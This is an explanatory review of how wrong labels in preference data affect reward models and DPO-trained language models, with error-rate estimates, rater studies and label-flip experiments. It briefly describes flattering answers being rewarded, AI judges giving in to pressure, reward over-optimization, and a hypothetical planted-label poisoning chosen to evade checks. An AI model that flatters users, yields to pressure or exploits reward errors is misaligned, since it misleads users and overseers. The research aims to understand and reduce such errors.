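# Do models learn the mistakes in their preference data, and can labels about its source help?

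## How do models learn from human preferences, and what is a wrong label?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers first train it on a vast collection of documents, from which it learns facts, mistakes and ways of speaking. They then train it further to answer questions the way they want. Much of this training uses comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same question and marks one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains the need for this further training using the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about the misconception but shouldn't present it as true in half of its answers on the subject.

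The comparisons come from paid contractors, users and often other AI models, and some of the comparisons are wrong. A wrong comparison may have no effect on the finished model or may give it a bad habit, depending first on how training uses the comparison.

### From a comparison to a changed model

Suppose a user with a cold tells a model that she plans to ask her doctor for antibiotics and wants to know whether that is a good plan. Answer A says no, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act only on bacteria. Answer B praises her for looking after her health and says that antibiotics will help her recover sooner. A rater reads both and marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's mark form a preference pair.

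A preference label records only that a rater judged one answer better than another. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and both answers may be wrong. Some projects let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight steps, but then reduce this to "better" or "worse" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

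Nobody can ask a person about every answer a model might give. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater will choose A over B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

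Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. In an exercise from Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.2. The gap is 1.8, exp(−1.8) is about 0.165, and the probability is 1/1.165, or about 86%. Equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the gap, so a single score means nothing on its own, and scores of 103.0 and 101.2 would also give 86%.

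Training works in the opposite direction, starting from the recorded choices and adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the recorded choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.15 if the rater marked A and 1.95 if the rater marked B. The correction to the gap between the scores is proportional to the probability that the formula gave to the choice the rater did *not* make. A mark for A therefore widens the gap in proportion to 0.14, while a mark for B narrows it in proportion to 0.86, six times as much. This means a wrong label causes a larger correction when the reward model was more confident in the right choice. Whether the model ends up learning the wrong label depends on how many other pairs move its scores in the opposite direction.

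*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such scores to train a language model, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, 36 for nine answers, so a rater who accidentally put the worst of nine answers first would get eight pairs wrong. After training a reward model on the pairs, the team had the language model write new answers, scored each one with the reward model and adjusted the language model towards higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for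 answers that resemble the ones it was trained on. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In that last stage, the reward model scores the new answers in place of a human rater, so its flaws can affect even answers to prompts that no rater saw. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), reward models tend to memorize wrong patterns, and the reinforcement learning that follows amplifies the errors.

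Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the language model's own probabilities can do the work of the scores. The score of an answer becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training resists drift. These scores go into the same Bradley-Terry formula. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with no separate reward model and no fresh answers. At the outset every pair has equal weight. Later on, a pair weighs more if the model's ranking contradicts the label, and that includes any pair which the model ranks correctly and the rater got wrong. In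 this respect DPO offers no more shelter from a bad label than a reward model does.

### Random, systematic and planted errors

A tired rater who means to choose A but clicks B has made a random error. The error does not depend on what the answers contain, and the same slip could favour A in the next pair. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), which studies rating-scale labels rather than preference pairs, attributes such errors to momentary inattention and fatigue.

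Strict randomness is a simplification, though. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that the chance of a wrong label varies from pair to pair. Nearly all raters will reject an answer that plainly breaks an instruction in the prompt, but they will disagree much more when one answer is more practical and the other more empathetic.

A rater who likes agreement may choose B because it praises the user's plan. She will probably do the same when another user plans to stop taking blood-pressure pills. This is a systematic error, meaning that the wrong label recurs wherever answers share some feature, in this case flattery. Lambert lists flattery and excessive length among the biases that raters bring to preference data and that pass easily into the final model. Bista adds fluent wrong answers, which raters prefer because they sound confident. AI judges do not remove the problem, since they may have biases of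 their own.

A planted error is a wrong label that someone inserts on purpose to change the model. Suppose a maker of throat lozenges pays a rater to prefer every answer that mentions its brand. In the data, this looks much like a systematic error because the wrong labels share a feature. But the person planting the error chooses that feature, and could choose one so rare that ordinary checks would never include it.

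### Error and honest disagreement

If the example also had an answer C, as accurate as A but five times as long and very sympathetic, some raters would prefer A and others C, and neither choice would be a mistake.

Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of preference pairs in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that raters disagreed on the better answer in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. More than three quarters involved factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. In one case, a user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between an answer of 356 words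 and one of 53. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed or thought minor, contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Standard reward models handle such splits badly. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on the majority's choice and tested them on new pairs. On pairs where no rater had opposed the majority, the model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, that average was still 66%. The scores for pairs that divided the raters were similar to those for pairs on which they agreed.

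*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) makes this distinction mathematically, using one model for flipped labels and another for pairs so ambiguous that their labels are nearly random. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies it to data cleaning. It removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps cases where two raters agree on the better answer and disagree about whether the other is "normal" or "bad".

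Some labels express no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their eye. The paper also describes raters who are consistent but measure different things, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking either rater twice would not reveal the problem, so the question itself has to be improved.

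A label is wrong when the facts or the rating instructions settle the comparison and the label goes against them. Choosing B over A is wrong because antibiotics do not cure colds, while choosing C over A is a matter of taste. Some cases are less clear, such as how much accuracy an answer may give up to be kind. Automatic checks for suspect labels do not separate wrong labels from matters of taste. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports one such check, which flagged 1.4% of one public dataset and 47.8% of another.

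### What it means to absorb an error

Suppose the rater marked B as better, and a model trained on that pair. Three outcomes are worth keeping apart.

The model may memorize the example. It then scores B above A on this pair, but still scores the accurate answer higher when another user asks about antibiotics for the flu. Reward models are prone to memorizing. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings together, the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting.

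Or the model may repeat the error on new prompts, and favour the flattering answer for the user with the blood-pressure pills too. A model absorbs an error when it repeats the error beyond the examples that contained it.

The model may also learn the error only in certain contexts. For example, it might flatter users who mention that they are nurses and correct everyone else, and a test that included no such users would miss the problem.

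Errors that a model learns from its raters are hard to notice when the same kind of rater provides the test labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen raters' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they had trained on. That small drop is good evidence that the models had not merely learned the quirks of individuals. They could still have learned mistakes common to all five groups, since doing so would have raised their score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with the method, warned that success with the same pool of raters shows a good fit to their judgements but leaves open whether those judgements capture what matters.

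### Labels about the source

An error that appears only in a certain context is dangerous if nobody knows the context. If developers choose the context themselves, it might become useful: they could tie the error to a marker and then leave the marker out. This is the idea behind a context label, a piece of text or a special token that developers attach to a training example to describe it, for instance its source or its quality. A context label that tells where the example or the judgement came from is a provenance label. With one added, the pair from above might look like this:

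| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Provenance label | Judgement by a general rater without medical training |
| Prompt | I've caught a cold and plan to ask my doctor for antibiotics. Is that a good plan? |
| Answer A | No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act only on bacteria. |
| Answer B | Great plan! You clearly look after your health, and antibiotics will get you well sooner. |
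| Marked as better | B |

Ordinary training data has no such top row. The reward model receives only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, and many datasets do not record who judged what. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had previously been released with only a combined verdict for each pair. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) suggests that this loses information about how raters differ. In its data, which are emotion labels on texts rather than preference pairs, differences between raters recur from item to item, and deleting the raters' identifiers removes this structure.

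Under the Bradley-Terry formula, provenance labels could keep conflicting judgments from cancelling out. If a general rater marks answer B as better and a physician marks answer A, then without labels the best fit is a score gap of zero, which gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. With labels, the reward model can fit both judgments by scoring B higher when the label names a general rater and A higher when it names a physician. Developers would then supply the physician label whenever they used the model to score answers.

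The formula doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution. Only the gap between two scores counts, so a reward model that deducted points from everything a general rater had judged would gain nothing, because A and B would lose the same number of points. The model has to learn that the label changes which answer wins, and apply this to topics on which it never saw a physician and a general rater disagree. It might instead learn a bit of flattery from every pair, regardless of the label.

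Experiments still need to test when models learn the errors in their preference data, and whether they learn fewer of them if the data include labels for source, quality or evaluator.

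## How often are preference labels wrong, and why?

Preference datasets don't come with known correct labels, so researchers estimate how many of a dataset's labels are wrong by comparing them with another judgment. That judgment may come from a classifier, other reward models, a second group of people, or the same rater at another time. These comparisons measure different things, and published estimates range from under 2% to nearly half.

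### Estimates for named datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports the widest range. It checked five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags an example when a classifier confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one.

| Dataset | Who judged | Form of the judgement | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 | 1.44% |
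| HelpSteer | People | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI (GPT-4) | Overall score, 1 to 10 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Choice between two answers | 38.97% |
| SHP | Reddit users | Which of two comments got more votes | 47.77% |

The flagged errors are unconfirmed, since the paper reports no human check of them. The flags also depend on how well a classifier can predict the labels, which may be very hard for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The paper counts 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the training set, which suggests that the classifier saw each answer alone and had to guess whether a rater had chosen it. The label on a good answer that lost to a better one would then look like a mistake. The three datasets with low rates avoid this problem because each answer has its own score.

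SHP's rate is close to 50%, roughly the rate expected if the predictions were unrelated to the labels. The gap between 1.44% and 47.77% therefore probably reflects the form of the labels more than how careful the raters were.

Agreement between people is also hard to convert into an error rate. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters of HH-RLHF about 63% of the time, and takes this to imply that 10–15% of the labels are noise. Other assumptions give different rates. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels would be wrong. If researchers and raters erred independently and equally often, each group would be wrong about 25% of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63. If they differed only in taste, no labels would be wrong.

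Some projects discard the pairs their raters disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media besides text, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators could not agree on which output was better. They disagreed even though they were PhD students working from explicit written criteria.

### When eight reward models oppose the rater

Yeh, Tao and colleagues studied HH-RLHF more closely in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024). They took eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. For each pair in the dataset, they counted how many of the eight scored the rater's chosen answer higher than the other.

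All eight models disagreed with 7.11% of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 18.66%. Together these are the "over 25%" of the dataset that the paper calls unreliable. The unreliable share was 21% in the part of the dataset about helpfulness and 39% in the part about harmlessness. In one pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater preferred an answer that suggests asking the dog what it needs over one that recommends a bed and some toys, and all eight models disagreed.

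The committee seems right about the dog, but its disagreement doesn't prove human error. Suppose two answers are equally good and each model picks one at random. In 36% of such pairs, three or fewer of the eight models will agree with the rater, although nobody has made a mistake. All eight will disagree with the rater in only 0.4% of them, so chance cannot explain the 7.11%. A shared bias could explain some of it, though. Developers often train reward models on the same data, such as UltraFeedback. If that data biased all eight toward long answers, they would all disagree with a rater who rightly preferred a short one.

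Yeh and colleagues compared the committee's votes with human judgments. Three annotators judged 160 of the pairs again, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The more models had agreed with a label, the more often the new annotators agreed with it too, so the committee's votes carry information about quality. But agreement among the annotators was only fair to moderate. In the harmlessness part, they often called both answers bad, which the reward models could not do.

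### Six causes of unreliable labels

The annotators also explained their choices in writing, and Yeh and colleagues used these notes to identify six causes. The simplest is mislabelling. In one example, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks what else to try. The chosen answer suggests board games again, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together.

Other labels depend on who is judging. Some questions are highly subjective, such as whether it is better to recommend shopping or a zoo visit to a traveller. Raters may also apply different criteria, with one preferring a direct answer and another preferring a follow-up question. Even raters who agree on the criteria may set different thresholds, so if two answers both give poor tips for keeping cool, one rater may dismiss both while another favours the better-worded one.

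Sometimes both answers are bad. Both may give harmful advice, for instance on killing birds or cheating in exams, or both may be false or irrelevant, as when they digress about TV shows. A rater who has to choose anyway will pick at random or go by some trivial detail.

Yeh and colleagues worked out how often each cause occurred in three kinds of problem case:

| Cause | All eight models and most new annotators opposed the label | New annotators called both answers bad | New annotators disagreed with one another |
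|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Only mislabelling produces labels that are plainly wrong. Even if the new annotators had disagreed with every label that all eight models disagreed with, mislabelling would account for 64% of 7.11%, or about 4.5% of the dataset, which is far below both 25% and 39%. The figure is rough because only 40 of the re-judged pairs were ones where all eight models disagreed with the label. It also leaves out mislabelled pairs where at least one model agreed with the label, and any mistakes that raters and models share, such as a preference for flattery.

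Most of the other causes are matters of taste or faults in the task, which fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters mostly disagree because of style or vague prompts. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotator, and points out that they interact. For example, when both answers in a pair are harmful, the data contain no good option, but annotators still have to choose one. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option, which would let developers remove such pairs.

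Even careful raters can lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI labelling, notes that its annotators may not have been experts in every kind of mathematics and coding problem. Software bugs also cause some wrong labels. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the winning answer in nearly half of all examples.

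### The same rater, a different score

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had judged the same thing more than once, because comparing raters with one another does not show whether any of them has a stable opinion. The data are scores from 0 to 100, not preference pairs.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, researchers found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of geocaching at 89 and later at 15. The researchers concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the content offered no basis for a real preference. In 14 more, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced on one occasion and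 evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, including a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

It is less clear how common such reversals are. The paper counts 136 inconsistent pairs of scores out of 683 in PRISM, or 20%, but an appendix gives 55% for the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers. In the others, the rater may have had good reason to give different scores.

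The researchers then asked what happens if inconsistent raters are left out. They used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. For each rater, they compared how widely scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied in random selections of that rater's scores. They simulated panels of five raters, who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful.

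According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, compared with panels drawn from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine both tests. Removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of the verdicts.

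The more consistent raters also scored prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Including the inconsistent raters therefore makes the verdicts more lenient, so inconsistency in this dataset is not just random error around a shared opinion. Developers could not easily screen out such raters beforehand, since age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the differences.

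The stricter verdicts are not necessarily better. A rater who carefully separates mild from serious prompts within a theme will give widely varying scores, which this measure counts as inconsistency. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Scores may also overstate the problem for preference pairs, because a rater in a harsh mood can give both answers lower scores and still choose the same one.

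### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Wu's own experiment did use preference pairs. It adapted a psychology method in which people choose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. In the original study, people showed what psychologists call choice blindness: they noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

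Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked each of them to choose between the answers in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single answer as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

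In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information".

Participants' justifications drew on the substituted answer in 21% of the swaps and on the answer they had really chosen in 34.5%, so some memory of the original choice remained. In another 35.5%, the justification was too vague to attribute to either answer.

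The experiment gives little evidence about how many labels are wrong, because Wu made the swaps after the participants had chosen. It does undermine the idea that a rater's written reasons can confirm a label. The swaps were also hard to notice because participants had to remember which answer they had picked, whereas professional platforms often keep both answers on screen. Language models, not people, decided which justifications counted as objections, although that is a simple task.

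The participants' choices matched the labels in HH-RLHF 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On these pairs, one person's label is therefore weak evidence of what another person would prefer. The pairs may not be typical of the dataset, because Wu selected them partly by length.

AI judges fail in a different way. They give in to mild pressure far more often than they accept a false claim about which answer they chose. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers and then calmly told each model that it had picked the other one. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. A few models relied on their earlier reasoning to resist the claim. When Wu had the models state only their choice, without reasoning, four accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it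 less often, and six almost never accepted it with or without the reasoning. When Wu instead said that the other answer was much better and asked the models to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

### What the rater believes about the model

A label can also depend on what the rater thinks the model is capable of, which neither answer shows. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who wrongly assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer it. Training may then produce a car that takes the cliff road and falls off.

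They tested the idea in a simulation on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The simulated driver made random moves at a set rate, and the simulated rater assumed a rate that could be right or wrong. When the driver never moved at random, labels based on the correct assumption led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when the rater assumed random moves half the time. When the driver moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with the correct assumption and −8.45 when the rater assumed perfect driving. With 10% random moves, however, assuming perfect driving gave a better result than the correct assumption.

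To test whether people's beliefs affect their preferences, the researchers recruited 259 participants and analysed the answers of 138. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

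This result comes from driving clips and may not carry over to written answers. If it does, a rater who doubts a model's medical knowledge might prefer a vague answer to a correct and specific one. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limitations before they start, but did not test whether this would produce a better model.

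## Do random errors average out?

If the only errors in preference data are accidental slips, a model can still learn which answers are better, though it learns a weaker preference for them. This requires enough data and a model that does not memorize individual labels.

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose that 90% of attentive raters would prefer the accurate answer about antibiotics (A) to the flattering one (B). Call this share P. Suppose also that a slip reverses each label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. A label can then favour A in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and does not slip, which has probability (1−e)P, or the rater prefers B and slips, which has probability e(1−P). Together these give the share of labels that favour A:

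$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but lets the error rate e differ from pair to pair. If e is a constant 0.2 and the true share favouring A is 0.9, the observed share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 0.74. Most labels still favour A, but the gap between the two scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05, because the Bradley-Terry formula makes that gap the logarithm of P/(1−P), where P is the share favouring A.

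Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

$$P_{\text{observed}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When e is below 0.5, the factor 1−2e is positive, so the answer that most attentive raters prefer also gets most of the labels. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 most labels go to the worse answer.

The smaller gap weakens the effect of training. If β, the setting that resists drift, equals 1, then a gap of 2.20 multiplies the tuned model's odds of writing A rather than B by nine. A gap of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. Developers could make up for an even shrinkage by lowering β, but flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

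| Attentive raters who prefer A | True gap | Gap with 20% flips | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

If 20% of labels are flipped at random and training doesn't correct for this, the gap between two answers' scores can't exceed 1.39, even if every attentive rater agrees. An answer that 99% of attentive raters would reject therefore scores only slightly lower than one that 90% would reject.

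### How much data it takes

The formula describes the average over very many labels. In the example, a single label favours B 26% of the time. If 11 people judged the pair, each with the same chance of a slip, a majority would favour B about 4% of the time. With 101 people, this would happen less than once in a million times.

Developers rarely collect 101 labels for one pair, and often collect just one, so errors have to average out across pairs. This can happen only if the model treats many different pairs as instances of the same question, such as whether an accurate answer is better than a flattering one.

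*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* proves that random errors can average out in DPO and related methods under certain assumptions. The theorem assumes that there are two kinds of prompts, each with its own correct answer, and that the model's internal representations of each kind cluster around their own direction. It also assumes that preference labels are flipped independently of one another and that training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. If the two clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly until the flip rate nears 50%. With more training examples, the flip rate can get closer to 50% before accuracy falls.

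Where the clusters are loose or close together, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That factor is 1 for clean labels, about 2.8 when 20% are flipped, and 25 when 40% are flipped.

The paper tests these predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, on statements that express some trait, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up under more flips for "willingness to make acausal trades", which the model's representations separated well, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", which they separated poorly. A version of Llama that Meta had tuned to follow instructions separated both traits better and was more robust to flips. How well errors average out therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

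These traits are much simpler than most preference data. The theorem treats each answer as a single token, whereas two real answers may differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else. It also guarantees only that the model ranks answers correctly. The model's scores can still understate how much better one answer is.

### When a model memorizes the wrong labels

The theorem requires training to stop early, which matters because long training can undo the averaging. Suppose the accurate answer is always better, but random errors have reversed 10% of a dataset's labels. A reward model that has learned only the general rule "accurate answers win" will settle at a gap of 2.20 between the two answers' scores. At that gap, each correct label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.1 and each wrong label pushes them together with a strength of 0.9, so nine correct labels exactly balance one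 wrong one.

The model can reduce its loss further only by telling the wrongly labelled pairs apart from the others. Because the slips were random, the quality of the answers won't help it do this, but incidental details will, such as the mention of a particular pharmacy. A model with enough capacity can use such details to memorize the exceptions. Xu and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, write that neural networks usually learn general patterns first and later fit the noise in individual examples.

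A model can memorize an exception without changing how it treats new pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization on two datasets of human preferences without adding any errors. They trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of five. They then compared how well the model predicted the rater's choice on a pair when it had trained on that pair and when it had not.

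The reward models had learned to favour longer and more complex answers. When a rater had chosen the simpler answer, the models tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. On unseen pairs they still favoured length and complexity. Models may often learn random errors the same way, as exceptions they never apply to other pairs. But these reward models learned correct labels this way too. When a rater rightly preferred a brief answer, the models learned which answer was better in that pair but little about brevity in general.

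Stopping training early does not remove all the damage. *PaTaRM* (2025) retrained a Bradley-Terry reward model with some labels randomly flipped. The model's best performance at any point in training declined steadily as more labels were flipped, so the decline cannot be due only to training for too long.

### Choosing answers by their scores

Even small errors in a reward model's scores can grow when developers use them to train a language model. Suppose 100 answers are equally good, but each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero over all 100 answers, but the highest score will on average be 2.5 points too high, because the answer with the largest upward error ranks first. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of high-scoring answers, so it favours answers whose scores are too high.

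Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed how far this kind of selection can go. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K measures how far the language model may move from its starting point. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no real gain and risks making the answers worse. More data raises this ceiling slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 12%.

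Aouad and colleagues proved that the same law holds for noisy labels if the noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes mistakes common between similar answers and rare between very different ones. Such noise lowers the guaranteed gain by a constant factor but doesn't change how the gain grows with data. The law also fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human raters, labelled up to 300,000 pairs for much smaller reward models.

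*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) shows optimization going too far. The reward model's scores kept rising during reinforcement learning, but human evaluators found the language model better after 79 steps and much worse after 158. In a separate test, the researchers added 15% label noise to the reward models' training data, and all the training methods they compared did worse according to the "gold" reward model, which represented true quality.

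### Flipping labels in real preference data

In several experiments, researchers flipped labels at random in existing preference datasets and then trained models with DPO. The datasets already contained errors, so the flips added to an unknown amount of noise. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares the trained model's answers with the same model's answers before preference training. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measures how often the trained model ranks two answers correctly. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the model with one trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate would mean the flips did not make the model worse.

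| Experiment | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*: wins on HH-RLHF | 85.4% | – | 80.4% | – | 69.8% |
| *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*: wins on TL;DR, a summarization dataset | 72.2% | – | 64.6% | – | 56.1% |
| *Learning Where It Matters*: ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
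| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*: wins against clean-label DPO | – | 45.9% | – | 34.5% | – |

In every row, the model still learned something at the highest flip rate tested, as the formula predicts for rates below 50%. But the losses were substantial, and on TL;DR the trained model's lead over an even split fell from 22 points to 6. Ranking accuracy barely changed with up to 20% of labels flipped, but the quality of the written answers had already dropped by then. This difference could arise if the flips mainly shrank the gaps between scores, although the rows come from different models and tests.

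Some tasks appear to be more sensitive to flipped preference labels. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flips could reduce the win rate by 30%.

### Wrong ratings on a seven-step scale

Preference labels can have random errors other than flips. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied labels that record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), where 0 means about equal. Their method learns the boundaries between these ratings.

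They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the ratings in two ways. In one test, they replaced each selected rating with one drawn at random from the seven possible ratings. In the other, they moved each selected rating one step up or down with equal probability.

A random replacement is milder than a flip because only some replacements reverse the preference. If the original rating favoured A, three of the seven possible replacements also favour A, one is a tie, and three favour B. The table shows the share of replacements that reverse the preference alongside the average scores on RewardBench, where guessing would give 0.5.

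| Ratings corrupted | Preferences reversed by random replacement | Score after random replacement | Score after one-step shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The reward model still ranked most pairs correctly when 75% of the ratings were random, and its score fell close to chance only when all of them were. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% corruption "matches the clean baseline". That is true on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, where the score went from 0.654 to 0.655, but on RewardBench the score fell by 3.9 points. That drop could be due to chance, since the scores after one-step shifts also vary by 3.8 points without a clear trend.

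The one-step shifts did little harm, but they never reverse a preference. At most, they turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The result shows that a reward model can tolerate errors in the strength of a preference, but it gives little evidence about errors in which answer is better.

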